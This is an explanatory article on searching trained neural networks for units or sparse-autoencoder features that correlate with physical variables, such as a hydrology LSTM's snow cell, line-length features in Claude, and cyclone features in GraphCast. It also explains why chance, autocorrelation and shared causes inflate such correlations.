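# Searching neural networks for units that correlate with a physical variable, and what the correlations show

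## How a correlation search works and what it claims

In a correlation search, a researcher tries to interpret a trained neural network by running it on data, recording the activity of each internal component and comparing that activity with a known quantity, such as snow depth, position or speed. The component that follows the quantity most closely is often named after it, as in "snow cell" or "position neuron". The method takes little compute, doesn't change the network and has long been used to study animal brains. A close match doesn't establish that the name is right, because it is compatible with several quite different accounts of what the component does.

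### Units, activations and target variables

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. The input may be a year of daily weather or the letters of a text encoded as numbers, and the output is a prediction, such as the flow of a river or the next letter. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are close to the correct answers. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The training data specify the inputs and the correct outputs, but nobody decides what any part of a hidden layer is for, so researchers have to search for what the parts represent.

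A unit, or neuron, is one scalar component of a hidden layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input or time step. For example, each layer's output in the base version of BERT, an early language model, has 768 units, according to the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses the word more loosely, counting any scalar function of the network's inputs as a unit, including weighted combinations of many neurons.

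The target variable is the known quantity that units are compared with, and it can be simulated rather than measured. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, compared the memory cells of a river-flow network with the water stored in snow and soil. Their data set had no observations of either, so they took the values from an established hydrological simulation. A unit can therefore match values that the simulation got wrong.

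### The search, step by step

A recent search inside a physics network is a good example of the procedure, partly because it did not produce a clear label. In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) studied Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter network that Polymathic AI trained to predict how fluids, plasmas and other continuous media evolve. They looked for anything inside Walrus that tracked enstrophy, a measure of how much swirling motion a flow contains. Enstrophy is the square of the local rotation, summed over the whole area.

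The researcher begins by choosing inputs. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used two-dimensional shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and curl into vortices, and they used enstrophy itself to choose one reference simulation. A search can only detect variation that the inputs contain. For example, no unit will correlate with snow depth if the inputs come from a river where it never snows.

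Next, the researcher runs the network with its weights fixed and stores the activations of one or more layers. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald recorded 2,816 activations from the middle of Walrus's 40 blocks. Then, as many researchers now do, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a large set of learned directions, called features, with only a few (here 32) active at once. Researchers often study features instead of single units because a unit may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The SAE for Walrus had 22,528 features, eight for every recorded activation.

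The recordings must then be matched to the target. Each feature had a value at every point of a 32-by-32 grid, whereas enstrophy is a single number per time step, so Rosenfeld and Sonnewald added up each feature's activation over the grid. Matching in time is harder, because Walrus receives six time steps at once and the river network of Kratzert and colleagues takes in 365 days of weather, so an activation today may reflect earlier conditions. *Biologically-Based Computation*, a work on models of neurons, defines tuning as a relationship between a neuron's activity and the whole history of the stimulus. Someone running a search has to decide whether to compare today's activation with today's value of the target, last week's or an average. The wrong delay can hide a real match, and trying many delays makes a false match more likely to turn up by chance.

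A program scores every unit by how closely its series correlates with the variable's, then sorts the scores. The best feature in Walrus reached 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1. To see what scores chance alone could produce, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and scored the features again; the 99th percentile of the shuffled scores was 0.30. About one feature in ten, or more than 2,000 features, scored above that threshold, so ranking first means less than a score of 0.85 suggests. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald took the large number of high-scoring features as a sign that enstrophy does not distinguish features very well.

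The researcher then looks at when and where the top unit is active. In Walrus, the top feature was active along the right side of a channel between fluid layers and in a diagonal stripe that moved and then faded. For features in general, the pattern could change completely from one time step to the next. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald identified the top feature only by its number, 11253. Many researchers name the unit they find, as Kratzert and colleagues did with their "snow-cell".

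Sajjad and colleagues call this kind of procedure neuron search. The researcher starts from a concept and looks for neurons associated with it. Concept search runs in the opposite direction, starting from a given neuron and looking for what its most activating inputs have in common. Neuron search always produces a top-ranked neuron, even when 20,000 units are ranked against an unrelated variable such as the price of tea.

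### The score

The usual score is Pearson's correlation coefficient. Write $a_t$ for the unit's activation at time step $t$, $z_t$ for the target variable, and $\bar a$ and $\bar z$ for their means over all $n$ steps. Then

$$
r=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(a_t-\bar a)(z_t-\bar z)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(z_t-\bar z)^2}}
$$

The numerator is large and positive when the activation and the target rise above and fall below their means at the same times. The denominator divides out the scale, so $r$ always lies between −1 and 1 and is the same whether the snow is measured in centimetres or inches.

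Suppose the snow depth on five days is 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres, and a unit's activations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The numerator is 17 and the denominator is about 17.3, so $r$ is 0.98. If every activation had the opposite sign, $r$ would be −0.98. The match would be just as close, and a search that ranks units by the absolute value of $r$ would give the unit the same rank.

Other scores measure something else:

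- Rank correlation (Spearman's, which Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used) measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, in a straight line or not; in the snow example it is exactly 1.
- Intersection over union (IoU) takes the inputs on which the unit exceeds a threshold and the inputs on which the target is present, and divides the number in both groups by the number in at least one.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random input with some property produces a higher activation than a random input without it.
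- Mutual information measures how far knowledge of the activation reduces uncertainty about the target, whatever the shape of the relationship.

A unit that wins on one of these scores may lose on another.

### From tuning curves to the line-length cell

Physiologists used electrodes to do much the same thing long before there were large artificial networks to search. Their standard tool is the tuning curve, which Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, define as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. In the classic example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied the visual cortex of cats. Many of the neurons fired at a rate that depended on the position and tilt of an edge in the animal's view, with a bell-shaped tuning curve around a preferred tilt, according to Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) in *Neural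 tuning and representational geometry*.

Physiologists commonly name a neuron after the stimulus at the peak of its tuning curve, but that is not always the stimulus the neuron encodes best. Butts and Goldman explain that the curve is flat at the peak, so a small change in the stimulus hardly alters the firing rate, and the neuron separates similar stimuli best on the slopes. In their calculations for a typical bell-shaped curve with little noise, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak. With four times as much noise, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak itself. Which stimulus the neuron encodes best therefore depends on the noise as well as on the average responses that the curve shows. Kriegeskorte and Wei add that a tuning curve is a useful description, but that people who mistake it for a mechanism tend to overlook the influence of context and of the rest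 of the population. Their warning applies equally to artificial networks.

A well-known early case in an artificial network comes from Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei's *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015). They trained networks to read text one character at a time and predict the next character. The texts were Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). They concentrated on the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a set of memory cells from each step to the next. Learned gates control whether each cell takes in new content, resets or passes its value on.

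One of these cells followed position in the line. Its value was high at the start of a line and fell slowly with each character until the next newline. Other cells were active inside quotation marks or comments, or grew more active as the indentation of a block of code increased. Karpathy and colleagues displayed the cells by colouring each character from red to blue according to the cell's value. A quotation cell stayed reliable over a stretch of about 230 characters, even though the error signal during training could reach back only 100, so its behaviour held over longer distances than training could directly reward.

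Still, this evidence came only from observation. In their comparison of methods, Sajjad and colleagues list the visual approach of Karpathy and colleagues as one that depends on human judgement and does not connect the interpretation to the network's predictions. A cell that counts down to the newline would obviously help a network predict newlines, which is a good reason to suspect that the network uses it but does not show that it does.

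A decade later, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied the same quantity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They found ten features that together cover the number of characters since the last newline, rather than a single line-length cell. Each feature is active over its own range (one from roughly 35 to 55 characters, another from 45 to 65), and the ranges widen as the count grows. The tuning curves look rather like those of place cells, the neurons in a mammal's brain that fire at particular locations.

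### Instruments beyond the single unit

Finding those features, and testing them, took more than a ranking of units. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, which a researcher trains to predict the target variable from many units together. Like a correlation score, it only observes. Other methods interfere with the network:

- Ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero, with its mean or with its value on another input, and measures the change in the output.
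- Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another, to see what it restores or breaks.
- Steering pushes the activations along a chosen direction in order to change the output.

According to *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), most existing approaches search for hidden-layer patterns that correlate with human concepts. The paper instead proposes measuring how hidden neurons drive the output.

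### Four claims

Reports of a successful search tend to run together four claims:

1. Tracking: on these data, the unit's activation rises and falls with the variable.
2. Readability: an observer can recover the variable from the network's activations.
3. Use: the network relies on this unit to produce its output.
4. Meaning: the variable is what the unit stands for.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in the literature in which researchers with only associational evidence write as though they had intervened.

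Showing that a unit tracks a variable requires a score for how closely the two correspond, preferably computed on data that were not used to select the unit. That score has to be compared with the score that chance or a shared cause, such as the season, would produce. The claim applies only to the data tested. Some people would say that a unit that tracks a variable already represents it. *Use and usability* (2026) sets out several senses of "representation". In the least demanding sense, any internal state that depends statistically on a state of the world represents it, provided the dependence is not spurious. A person's heart rate represents their excitement in this sense. This is a legitimate use of the word, but it makes representation very easy to find.

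To show that a variable is readable, a researcher needs a probe that predicts it on fresh data and some check that the probe has not simply learned the task itself. A unit that tracks the variable closely makes it readable, but a variable can be readable without such a unit. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe for the character count after the first layer, and it explained 98.5% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.985$). They cautioned that the model need not represent the count along a single line, and found that the average activations for successive counts trace a twisting curve, most of which fits in six dimensions. A researcher who ranked single units by their correlation with character count could miss this curve, or find one segment of it and mistake that for the whole representation.

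A correlation between a unit and a physical variable doesn't show that the network uses the unit. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero could track snow depth to the centimetre, yet changing its value would not change the forecast. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* defines the difference formally, using the example of a chatbot that refuses some prompts. Let $h$ be an internal state and $y$ whether the model refuses. An associational question asks whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, that is, whether knowing the state helps to predict refusal. An interventional question asks about $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, the probability of refusal when the experimenter sets the state to a chosen value $\tilde h$. In the snow example, knowing the unit's value could help to predict the forecast even though setting that value would have no effect on it.

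Gurnee and colleagues did intervene on the character count. When they set the subspace that carries the count to zero in an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse only where a newline came next. In a passage whose current line was 42 characters long, they also swapped in the average activations for other counts, and the model's line-breaking changed accordingly. This is strong evidence that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace, but it does not show that the model relies on any one unit within it. Interventions can also mislead, and even a well-run one may be consistent with more than one explanation.

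Meaning is the most ambitious of the four, and calling a unit a "snow cell" asserts it. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) applies four criteria from neuroscience: sensitivity (the activity changes with the variable), specificity (it does not follow some other variable instead), invariance (the relationship stays the same when circumstances change) and functionality (the activity affects what happens downstream). A correlation search tests sensitivity. A unit that followed temperature or the time of year might correlate almost as well with snow depth, and only data in which snow and season do not vary together could reveal this.

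According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an activation pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. For example, a snow cell should be able to register snow that is not there. The character sequences that Gurnee and colleagues found to disrupt Claude's counting appear to cause errors of this sort. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything, but keeps conditions similar to the first two. On either view, a high correlation score is not enough to show that a unit represents a variable.

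No single experiment should be expected to do all of this. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) separates four relations between features of the world, neural responses and downstream effects, and finds that few studies provide evidence for all four. Strong evidence comes from combining several studies, which works only if it is clear which claim each one tested.

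## What screens of trained networks have found

The network in which Kratzert and colleagues found their snow cell is among the easiest to search, because it has only ten memory cells and hydrologists already know roughly what a river model should store. Even so, the evidence that the cell tracks snow is weaker than its name suggests.

### The snow cell

Kratzert and colleagues trained a separate LSTM for each of two river basins. The Clearwater River basin covers 3,357 square kilometres, and 56% of its precipitation falls at temperatures below freezing. The Little River basin covers 105 square kilometres and has no snow. Each network had one layer of ten units and a single output. Its input was a year of daily precipitation, solar radiation, vapour pressure, and minimum and maximum temperature. It was trained only to predict the river's discharge (the flow of water out of the basin) at the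 end of that year.

The networks predicted discharge reasonably well. Hydrologists commonly measure this with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

$$
\mathrm{NSE}=1-\frac{\sum_t (Q_m^t-Q_o^t)^2}{\sum_t (Q_o^t-\bar Q_o)^2},
$$

where $Q_m^t$ is the predicted discharge on day $t$, $Q_o^t$ the observed discharge and $\bar Q_o$ its mean. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the mean scores 0. On about 13 years of data that played no part in training, the network for the snowy basin scored 0.76 and the other 0.72.

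They compared the ten cells with three simulated stores of water: snow water equivalent, which is the water the basin would release if all its snow melted; an upper soil store, which governs how fast the river responds to rain; and a lower store of groundwater, which feeds the river in dry spells. They correlated each cell with each store over every year-long input sequence in the test period, then averaged the results. They displayed only correlations stronger than 0.5, so it is unclear whether the rest of the 30 cell-store pairs in each basin came close to 0.5 or were near zero. Each sequence also covers a full seasonal cycle, which can by itself make two series rise and fall together.

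Several cells in both basins correlated with both soil stores, so naming one of those cells after one of the stores would be fairly arbitrary. Kratzert and colleagues took the overlap as a sign that the network had more cells than it needed. Groundwater supplies about 66% of the flow in the snowy basin and 44% in the other, but the correlations with the groundwater store were much lower in the snowy basin, and the researchers could not explain why. They acknowledged that the correlations were difficult to interpret in detail and that the simulated reference states were "far from optimal", though they trusted the simulation to get the trends right.

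The snow cell is cell 4 of the Clearwater network, the cell with the highest correlation with snow water equivalent. To find out which weather drives it, they used integrated gradients, a method that divides a change in a network's output, or in any unit inside it, among the inputs. The method moves the input in small steps from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$ and averages how sensitive the chosen unit $F$ is to input $i$ along the way:

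$$
\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx\frac{x_i-x'_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F(\tilde x)}{\partial \tilde x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x=x'+\frac{k}{m}(x-x')}
$$

Here $F$ was the value of cell 4 on the last day of the sequence, and the number of steps $m$ was 1,000. The baseline was a sequence of zeros, which in the scaled inputs represents average weather every day.

The cell's behavior resembled that of a snowpack. Precipitation raised its value and solar radiation lowered it, and the inputs mattered only when temperatures were around or below freezing. The cell began to fill in October 1999 as temperatures dropped, and it emptied when the daily minimum rose above zero. This is better evidence than the correlation, because a cell that only tracked the time of year would not be expected to respond to precipitation. But it comes from a single input sequence, chosen as an illustration.

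The calculation also shows only how weather affects cell 4, not how cell 4 affects the predicted discharge. A separate experiment applied integrated gradients to the discharge. During the spring melt, the prediction depended on the previous 140 to 150 days of weather, compared with fewer than 10 to 20 days in summer. So the network uses winter weather to predict spring flow, but any of its ten cells could carry that information. A long memory isn't specific to snow either, since the network for the snowless basin reached a median of about 120 days in its wet season.

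Kratzert and colleagues did not ablate any cells, so whether the network uses cell 4 remains untested. They could have held the cell at its mean and checked whether the spring forecasts got worse, which would have taken little compute on a network of this size. Their evidence shows that the cell tracks simulated snow, rather than measured snow, and that snow can be read from it to some extent, though they did not fit a predictor to find out how well. The cell's name rests on a plausible explanation of its inputs. More recent work in hydrology does not always single out one cell. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats all the cells of a water store as representing it jointly.

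### Place and date in language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied networks millions of times larger, mainly Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used six lists of roughly 20,000 to 40,000 names each. Three lists contained places, one each for the world, the United States and New York City. The others contained historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and newspaper headlines with their publication dates.

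In "Language Models Represent Space and Time", Gurnee and Tegmark began with probes instead of single units. They ran each name through the model, stored the activations at its last token (a word or piece of a word) and trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date. On names the probe had not seen, the largest model's activations gave an $R^2$ of 0.91 for places in the world and 0.84 for the death dates of historical figures, but only 0.36 for places in New York. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

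A probe can reach a high $R^2$ even if the model records only which country a place is in. The probe could learn to add up the country signals, each weighted by that country's latitude, and put every French town in the middle of France, so the geography would be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country missing and then used them to locate places there. The error for each prediction was the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location than that prediction was, so random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error for world places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing. For New York, with a borough missing, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from guessing. Dates were affected much less, with the error rising only from 0.115 to 0.119 when a whole century of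 historical figures was left out. Gurnee and Tegmark called the results weak evidence that the model itself had learned the coordinates, and admitted that a hierarchy of yes-or-no signals, with borders other than those of countries, could still explain them.

They then searched for single units whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. A unit reads from the layer's activations through one set of weights and writes back through another. For the units they found, they checked whether the layer's activations, projected onto those weights, followed the true place or date. Some followed it quite closely. For unit 3610 in layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation with the release date of songs, films and books was 0.77. This search has an advantage over ranking units by their correlation, because the weights show what the unit reads or writes.

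A unit can encode a date without anything downstream depending on it, so the existence of such units is not the very strong evidence that Gurnee and Tegmark thought it was that the model uses these variables. The interventions in their appendix are better evidence. They gave the model a prompt stating that a work by a named artist "was written in 19", fixed unit 3610 at a series of values and recorded the probabilities of the next tokens. They did this for a song, a film and a book, and in all three cases changing this one unit could change the predicted decade. For comparison, they did the same with nine other units, which they describe as random but which were the first nine in the layer.

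They also set four units to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten passages of Wikipedia text in which each ablation most damaged the prediction of the next token. These lists raise doubts about the names:

- For one "space neuron", all ten passages were about climate. In seven of them the next token was a code in the Köppen system, such as the code for tropical savanna.
- For the other "space neuron", all ten concerned Europe, and in five the missing word was "Europe" itself.
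- For one "time neuron", none of the missing tokens was part of a date. Most of the passages were about pop singles, many of them from the early 1990s, and the missing token was usually the start of a title.
- For unit 3610, two of the ten missing tokens were digits of a year, and most of the others belonged to titles or names.

Climate varies with latitude, so a unit that responds to tropical climates would correlate with location without representing location. The time units are harder to judge. A model could well use the period to work out which single an artist had just released, which would justify calling the unit a time unit, but a unit for 1990s pop music would produce much the same list. The lists also include only the cases where ablation did the most damage, and omit the average damage and the damage from ablating an ordinary unit.

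The probes show that place and date can be read from the model, and the chosen units track them. The experiment with fixed values is direct evidence that one unit can affect a predicted date. This partly supports the claim that the model uses the unit, but forcing a unit to a value doesn't establish how much the model normally relies on it. Whether the units mean place or date remains open. In *muddles about models*, Gary Marcus had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". He was responding to a version that claimed "literal world models", whereas the later version claims only that language models have the basic ingredients of a world model. His objection is fair for the probes and the correlations, but it doesn't address the interventions.

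Llama-2 is now several generations old, and later studies of time in language models rely much more on intervention. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) swapped activations between prompts and traced a model's choice of the right verb tense for a given year to a small subspace instead of a single unit. In early layers, the swap still worked more than 90% of the time when the activations came from four-digit numbers that were not dates, so "number that looks like a year" may be a better label than "year". *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) tests its candidate features by suppressing and amplifying them. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) studies two timers that run at once. It separately measures how much information a plane in the activations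 contains, how much remains elsewhere after the plane is removed, and how the output changes when the activations move within the plane.

### Single units in a lander and a weather model

Labels are easier to check in physical simulations because the experimenter knows the exact value of every variable. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network that learned to land a small spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. The study divided position and velocity into ranges and looked for the combination of conditions that best overlapped with each unit's activity. Neuron 19 was active when both legs touched the ground. Neuron 41 was active when the craft was high up or moving fast sideways, a description that matched its activity almost perfectly, with an overlap of 0.999 out of 1. Someone who had compared neuron 41 only with altitude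 might well have named it an altitude cell and missed its link to sideways speed. These matches are evidence that the units track these conditions, but they do not show that the network needs either unit to land.

Single units do much worse in GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 nodes and stores 512 numbers at each node, which it updates through 16 layers. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, tested how well individual units in the eighth layer could mark the nodes inside tropical cyclones. They took the storms' outlines for 2019 to 2021 from a data set that volunteers had labelled, and scored the match by

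$$
F_1=\frac{2\,|A\cap M|}{|A|+|M|},
$$

where $A$ is the set of nodes that the unit marks as a cyclone and $M$ the set that really lies inside one. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two sets do not overlap.

The best single unit scored 0.01, and the best SAE feature from the same layer scored 0.48, so cyclones are far easier to find in this layer from learned combinations of units than from any unit alone. MacMillan and Ouellette describe the single unit as essentially a random predictor, which is slightly harsh. About 10,000 nodes lay outside a cyclone for every node inside one. At that ratio, a unit that marked every cyclone node plus 1% of the others would score only 0.02, and one that marked the whole globe would score about 0.0002. A unit at 0.01 may therefore carry some information about cyclones, but not enough to find one.

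They also found two SAE features that followed the measured extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year. This is surprising because GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. They suggested that the model infers it from the weather, but noted that they had shown only a correlation. Ice extent follows the seasons, as do many other things in the atmosphere, and another feature with a yearly cycle seemed to correspond to the heating of deserts.

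Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, came to a similar view of GraphCast's single units by visual inspection. They selected a region of Africa with a sharp change in humidity and computed the direction in which the activations there varied most. Activation along that direction closely matched the humidity map across much of the globe, including a swirl over the Atlantic. The individual units that contributed most to the direction showed less distinct patterns. Units could look more meaningful in their other example, waves of high and low pressure, where two units changed sign across a low-pressure trough. However, one of the two was also often strongly active over most of Africa, which has little to do with such waves. These matches, which Tempest and colleagues offer as hypotheses for further work, are at most suggestive evidence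 of tracking.

### Cyclone attributes in SAE features

SAE features match cyclones much better than units do, but a "cyclone feature" might match only one of a storm's attributes, such as its position, its strength or its characteristic pattern of low pressure. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) scored features on each of these three attributes separately in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*. They used GraphCast states from 2018 and 2019, after the period covered by the model's training data. These states included 205 cyclones at 2,115 six-hourly time steps. They ranked all 4,096 features of an SAE for the eighth layer by how well they matched the storms' positions, and 3,589 features had usable scores on all three attributes.

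Feature 613 had the highest median $F_1$ for position, at 0.512, which is equivalent to an intersection over union of about 0.34. The next three features scored 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154, and most features scored below 0.1. Within and around the storms, feature 613 also tended to be more active where pressure was lower, with a median rank correlation of 0.644.

To compare feature 613's response with storm strength, Liu and colleagues rescaled the feature's peak activation and the storm's lowest pressure to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The median difference was 0.180, so the feature typically responded more strongly than the storm's intensity warranted. This test is weaker than a correlation, because a feature that always responded at about the level of a typical storm would have a small difference even if it didn't follow changes in strength at all.

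Scores vary a lot around the medians. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, feature 613 was faint and patchy while the storm was forming. On 1 September, when the hurricane was fully developed, the feature's $F_1$ reached 0.846 and its pressure correlation 0.794. The feature then faded before the storm did. The name "cyclone feature" is therefore too broad, since the feature follows well-organised cyclones best.

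To see how widely each attribute was spread over the features, they turned the scores into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1 and computed an effective number of features,

$$
N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.
$$

The effective number of features would be 10 if ten features shared the total equally, and 1 if one feature had it all. It was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703.1 for strength. The overlap between position and pressure pattern was concentrated in about 4.4 features. Position was therefore not confined to one feature, even though one clearly ranked first, and hardly any features stood out for strength. Part of the overlap may come from the storms themselves, because a cyclone's low pressure is necessarily where the cyclone is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from the way GraphCast encodes storms or the way the SAE divides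 up the activations.

Searching thousands of features for the best match makes a chance match more likely. *PhysSAE* (2026), a screen of 512 SAE features against seven physical fields, accounts for this by shuffling each field 500 times, recording the best match among all the features each time, and comparing the real best match with these. Chance is not the main concern for feature 613, because cyclones cover so little of the globe that an unrelated feature would rarely overlap with them, let alone at most of 2,115 time steps.

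A more serious worry is that the feature may be a product of one particular SAE. Liu and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer, changing only the random seed. Each had a leading cyclone feature, but its median $F_1$ ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the runner-up from 0.027 to 0.308. The SAE that contains feature 613 had the highest value for both. With another seed, a researcher could have found two features almost tied and had much less reason to speak of *the* cyclone feature. In one of the five SAEs, the best feature for position was not the best of the top four for pressure. The pattern that recurred was looser, with several features sharing the information about a storm and some of them following both its position and its pressure.

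They repeated the analysis in all 16 layers, with five SAEs for each. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, so its activations might correspond to the present storm or the coming one. To check, they took each layer's leading feature and compared the same activations with the cyclone's current position and its position six hours later. The features matched the current position at least as well up to the seventh layer, and the later position better from the eighth layer on. The switch came one layer later for the pressure pattern, and strength showed hardly any change. This is what one would expect if GraphCast gradually turns a description of the current weather into a forecast.

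Together, these results are strong evidence of tracking, at least for position and pressure, because they hold across seeds and layers. They also show readability in a modest sense, since anyone can use the active nodes of one feature as a rough storm detector. Liu and colleagues claim no more than that. They write that the features establish "correspondence rather than use", and that only intervention or ablation could show whether GraphCast relies on them. MacMillan and Ouellette had already intervened on their own cyclone feature, and the forecast storms grew stronger or weaker as they turned it up or down.

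## How chance, slow drift and shared causes produce high correlations

Chance is unlikely to explain a feature that matches cyclones at thousands of time steps. But many searches have weaker evidence, because they compare thousands of units with one continuous record of a slowly changing variable. A unit can then correlate strongly with the variable even if the network has never learned it. The search keeps only the highest of many scores, two slowly changing series can easily rise or fall together by chance, and another factor, such as the season, may drive both the unit and the variable.

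### The best of many unrelated units

Suppose a network has 36,864 units (12 layers of 3,072), none of which has anything to do with snow. A researcher records 5,000 time steps and correlates every unit with snow depth. Assume for now that the time steps are independent of each other, as are the units, and that all values follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

An unrelated unit will rarely have a correlation of exactly zero with the variable. *Assessing time series correlation significance* explains that for two unrelated series of $n$ independent points, the transformed correlation $\operatorname{arctanh}(r)$ is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. With 5,000 steps, the standard deviation is 0.014, so any one unrelated unit will usually have a correlation between −0.03 and 0.03.

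But the researcher looks at the largest of 36,864 scores, ignoring the sign. A typical value for it is the threshold that the largest score exceeds half the time. If one unit exceeds the threshold with probability $p$, the probability that no unit does is $(1-p)^{36{,}864}$. Setting this to one half gives $p \approx 0.000019$, which corresponds to 4.28 standard deviations from the mean. The typical largest chance correlation is therefore

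$$
r_{\max}\approx\tanh\!\left(\frac{4.28}{\sqrt{5000-3}}\right)\approx 0.06 .
$$

A significance test that ignored the other 36,863 units would put the probability of getting such a score by chance at about one in 53,000. But the correlation is tiny, and trying 30 delays for every unit would raise it only to about 0.07. With this much independent data, selecting the best score can make an unrelated unit look statistically significant, but it can't produce a correlation of 0.5.

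Selection does far more damage when the data are few or when the researcher combines several units. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, define the maximum spurious correlation as the best score that pure noise $\varepsilon$ can reach with any weighted combination of $s$ predictors out of $p$:

$$
\widehat R_n(s,p)=\max_{|S|=s}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\widehat{\mathrm{corr}}_n\!\left(\varepsilon,\alpha^{\top}X_S\right).
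$$

Here $S$ is the chosen set of predictors, $X_S$ their values and $\alpha$ the weights. The snow example is the case $s=1$, and for independent predictors their theory also gives 0.06.

Fan and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements of gene activity. A standard selection method kept 25 of these, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. Fan and colleagues argue that such a fit is not impressive unless its correlation is high compared with the distribution of $\widehat R_n(25,p)$.

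If all the predictors were independent noise, the best one would typically reach a correlation of about 0.44 and so explain 19% of the variance. As a rough calculation, if each of 25 predictors in turn explained 19% of the remaining variance, only about 0.5% would be left unexplained. Real genes are not independent of each other, which would probably lower the share explained, but chance could clearly still produce 0.92. Chance could also produce a result this high when a researcher picks the 25 best units in a network and fits a probe to them on the same 90 inputs.

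### Slow drift and effective sample size

The assumption most likely to fail is that time steps are independent. Today's snow depth is close to yesterday's, and a memory cell's value usually changes little from one step to the next. The lag-one autocorrelation of a series is its correlation with itself one step earlier. The simplest model of such slow change is a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed fraction $a$ of the previous one plus fresh noise. The correlation between values $k$ steps apart is then $a^k$.

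Now take two unrelated series of this kind with lag-one autocorrelations $a$ and $b$. The chance correlation between them varies more than it would for independent points, and its variance grows by a factor of

$$
1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(ab)^k=\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}.
$$

Dividing the number of steps by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would produce the same spread of chance correlations:

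$$
n_{\mathrm{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}.
$$

Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace the formula to a 1935 paper by the statistician Bartlett. Climate researchers also use the formula, for example in *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall*.

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.99, then $ab$ is 0.9801 and 5,000 steps are equivalent to $5000\times 0.0199/1.9801$, or about 50, independent observations. An autocorrelation of 0.99 is not extreme. It means a disturbance takes 69 steps to fade by half, or about ten weeks in daily data. Kratzert and colleagues computed the snow cell's correlations on sequences one year long. With daily data and this autocorrelation, each sequence would be equivalent to fewer than four independent observations.

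With 50 in place of 5,000, the typical largest chance correlation among 36,864 units rises from 0.06 to about 0.55. The same calculation for smaller searches gives:

| Independent units searched | Typical largest correlation, 5,000 independent steps | Typical largest correlation, 5,000 steps worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 36,864 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

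Units in a real network partly duplicate each other, so 36,864 of them might behave like 1,000 independent ones. That would lower the largest chance correlation only slightly, to 0.46, because it depends much more on the effective number of time steps than on the number of units.

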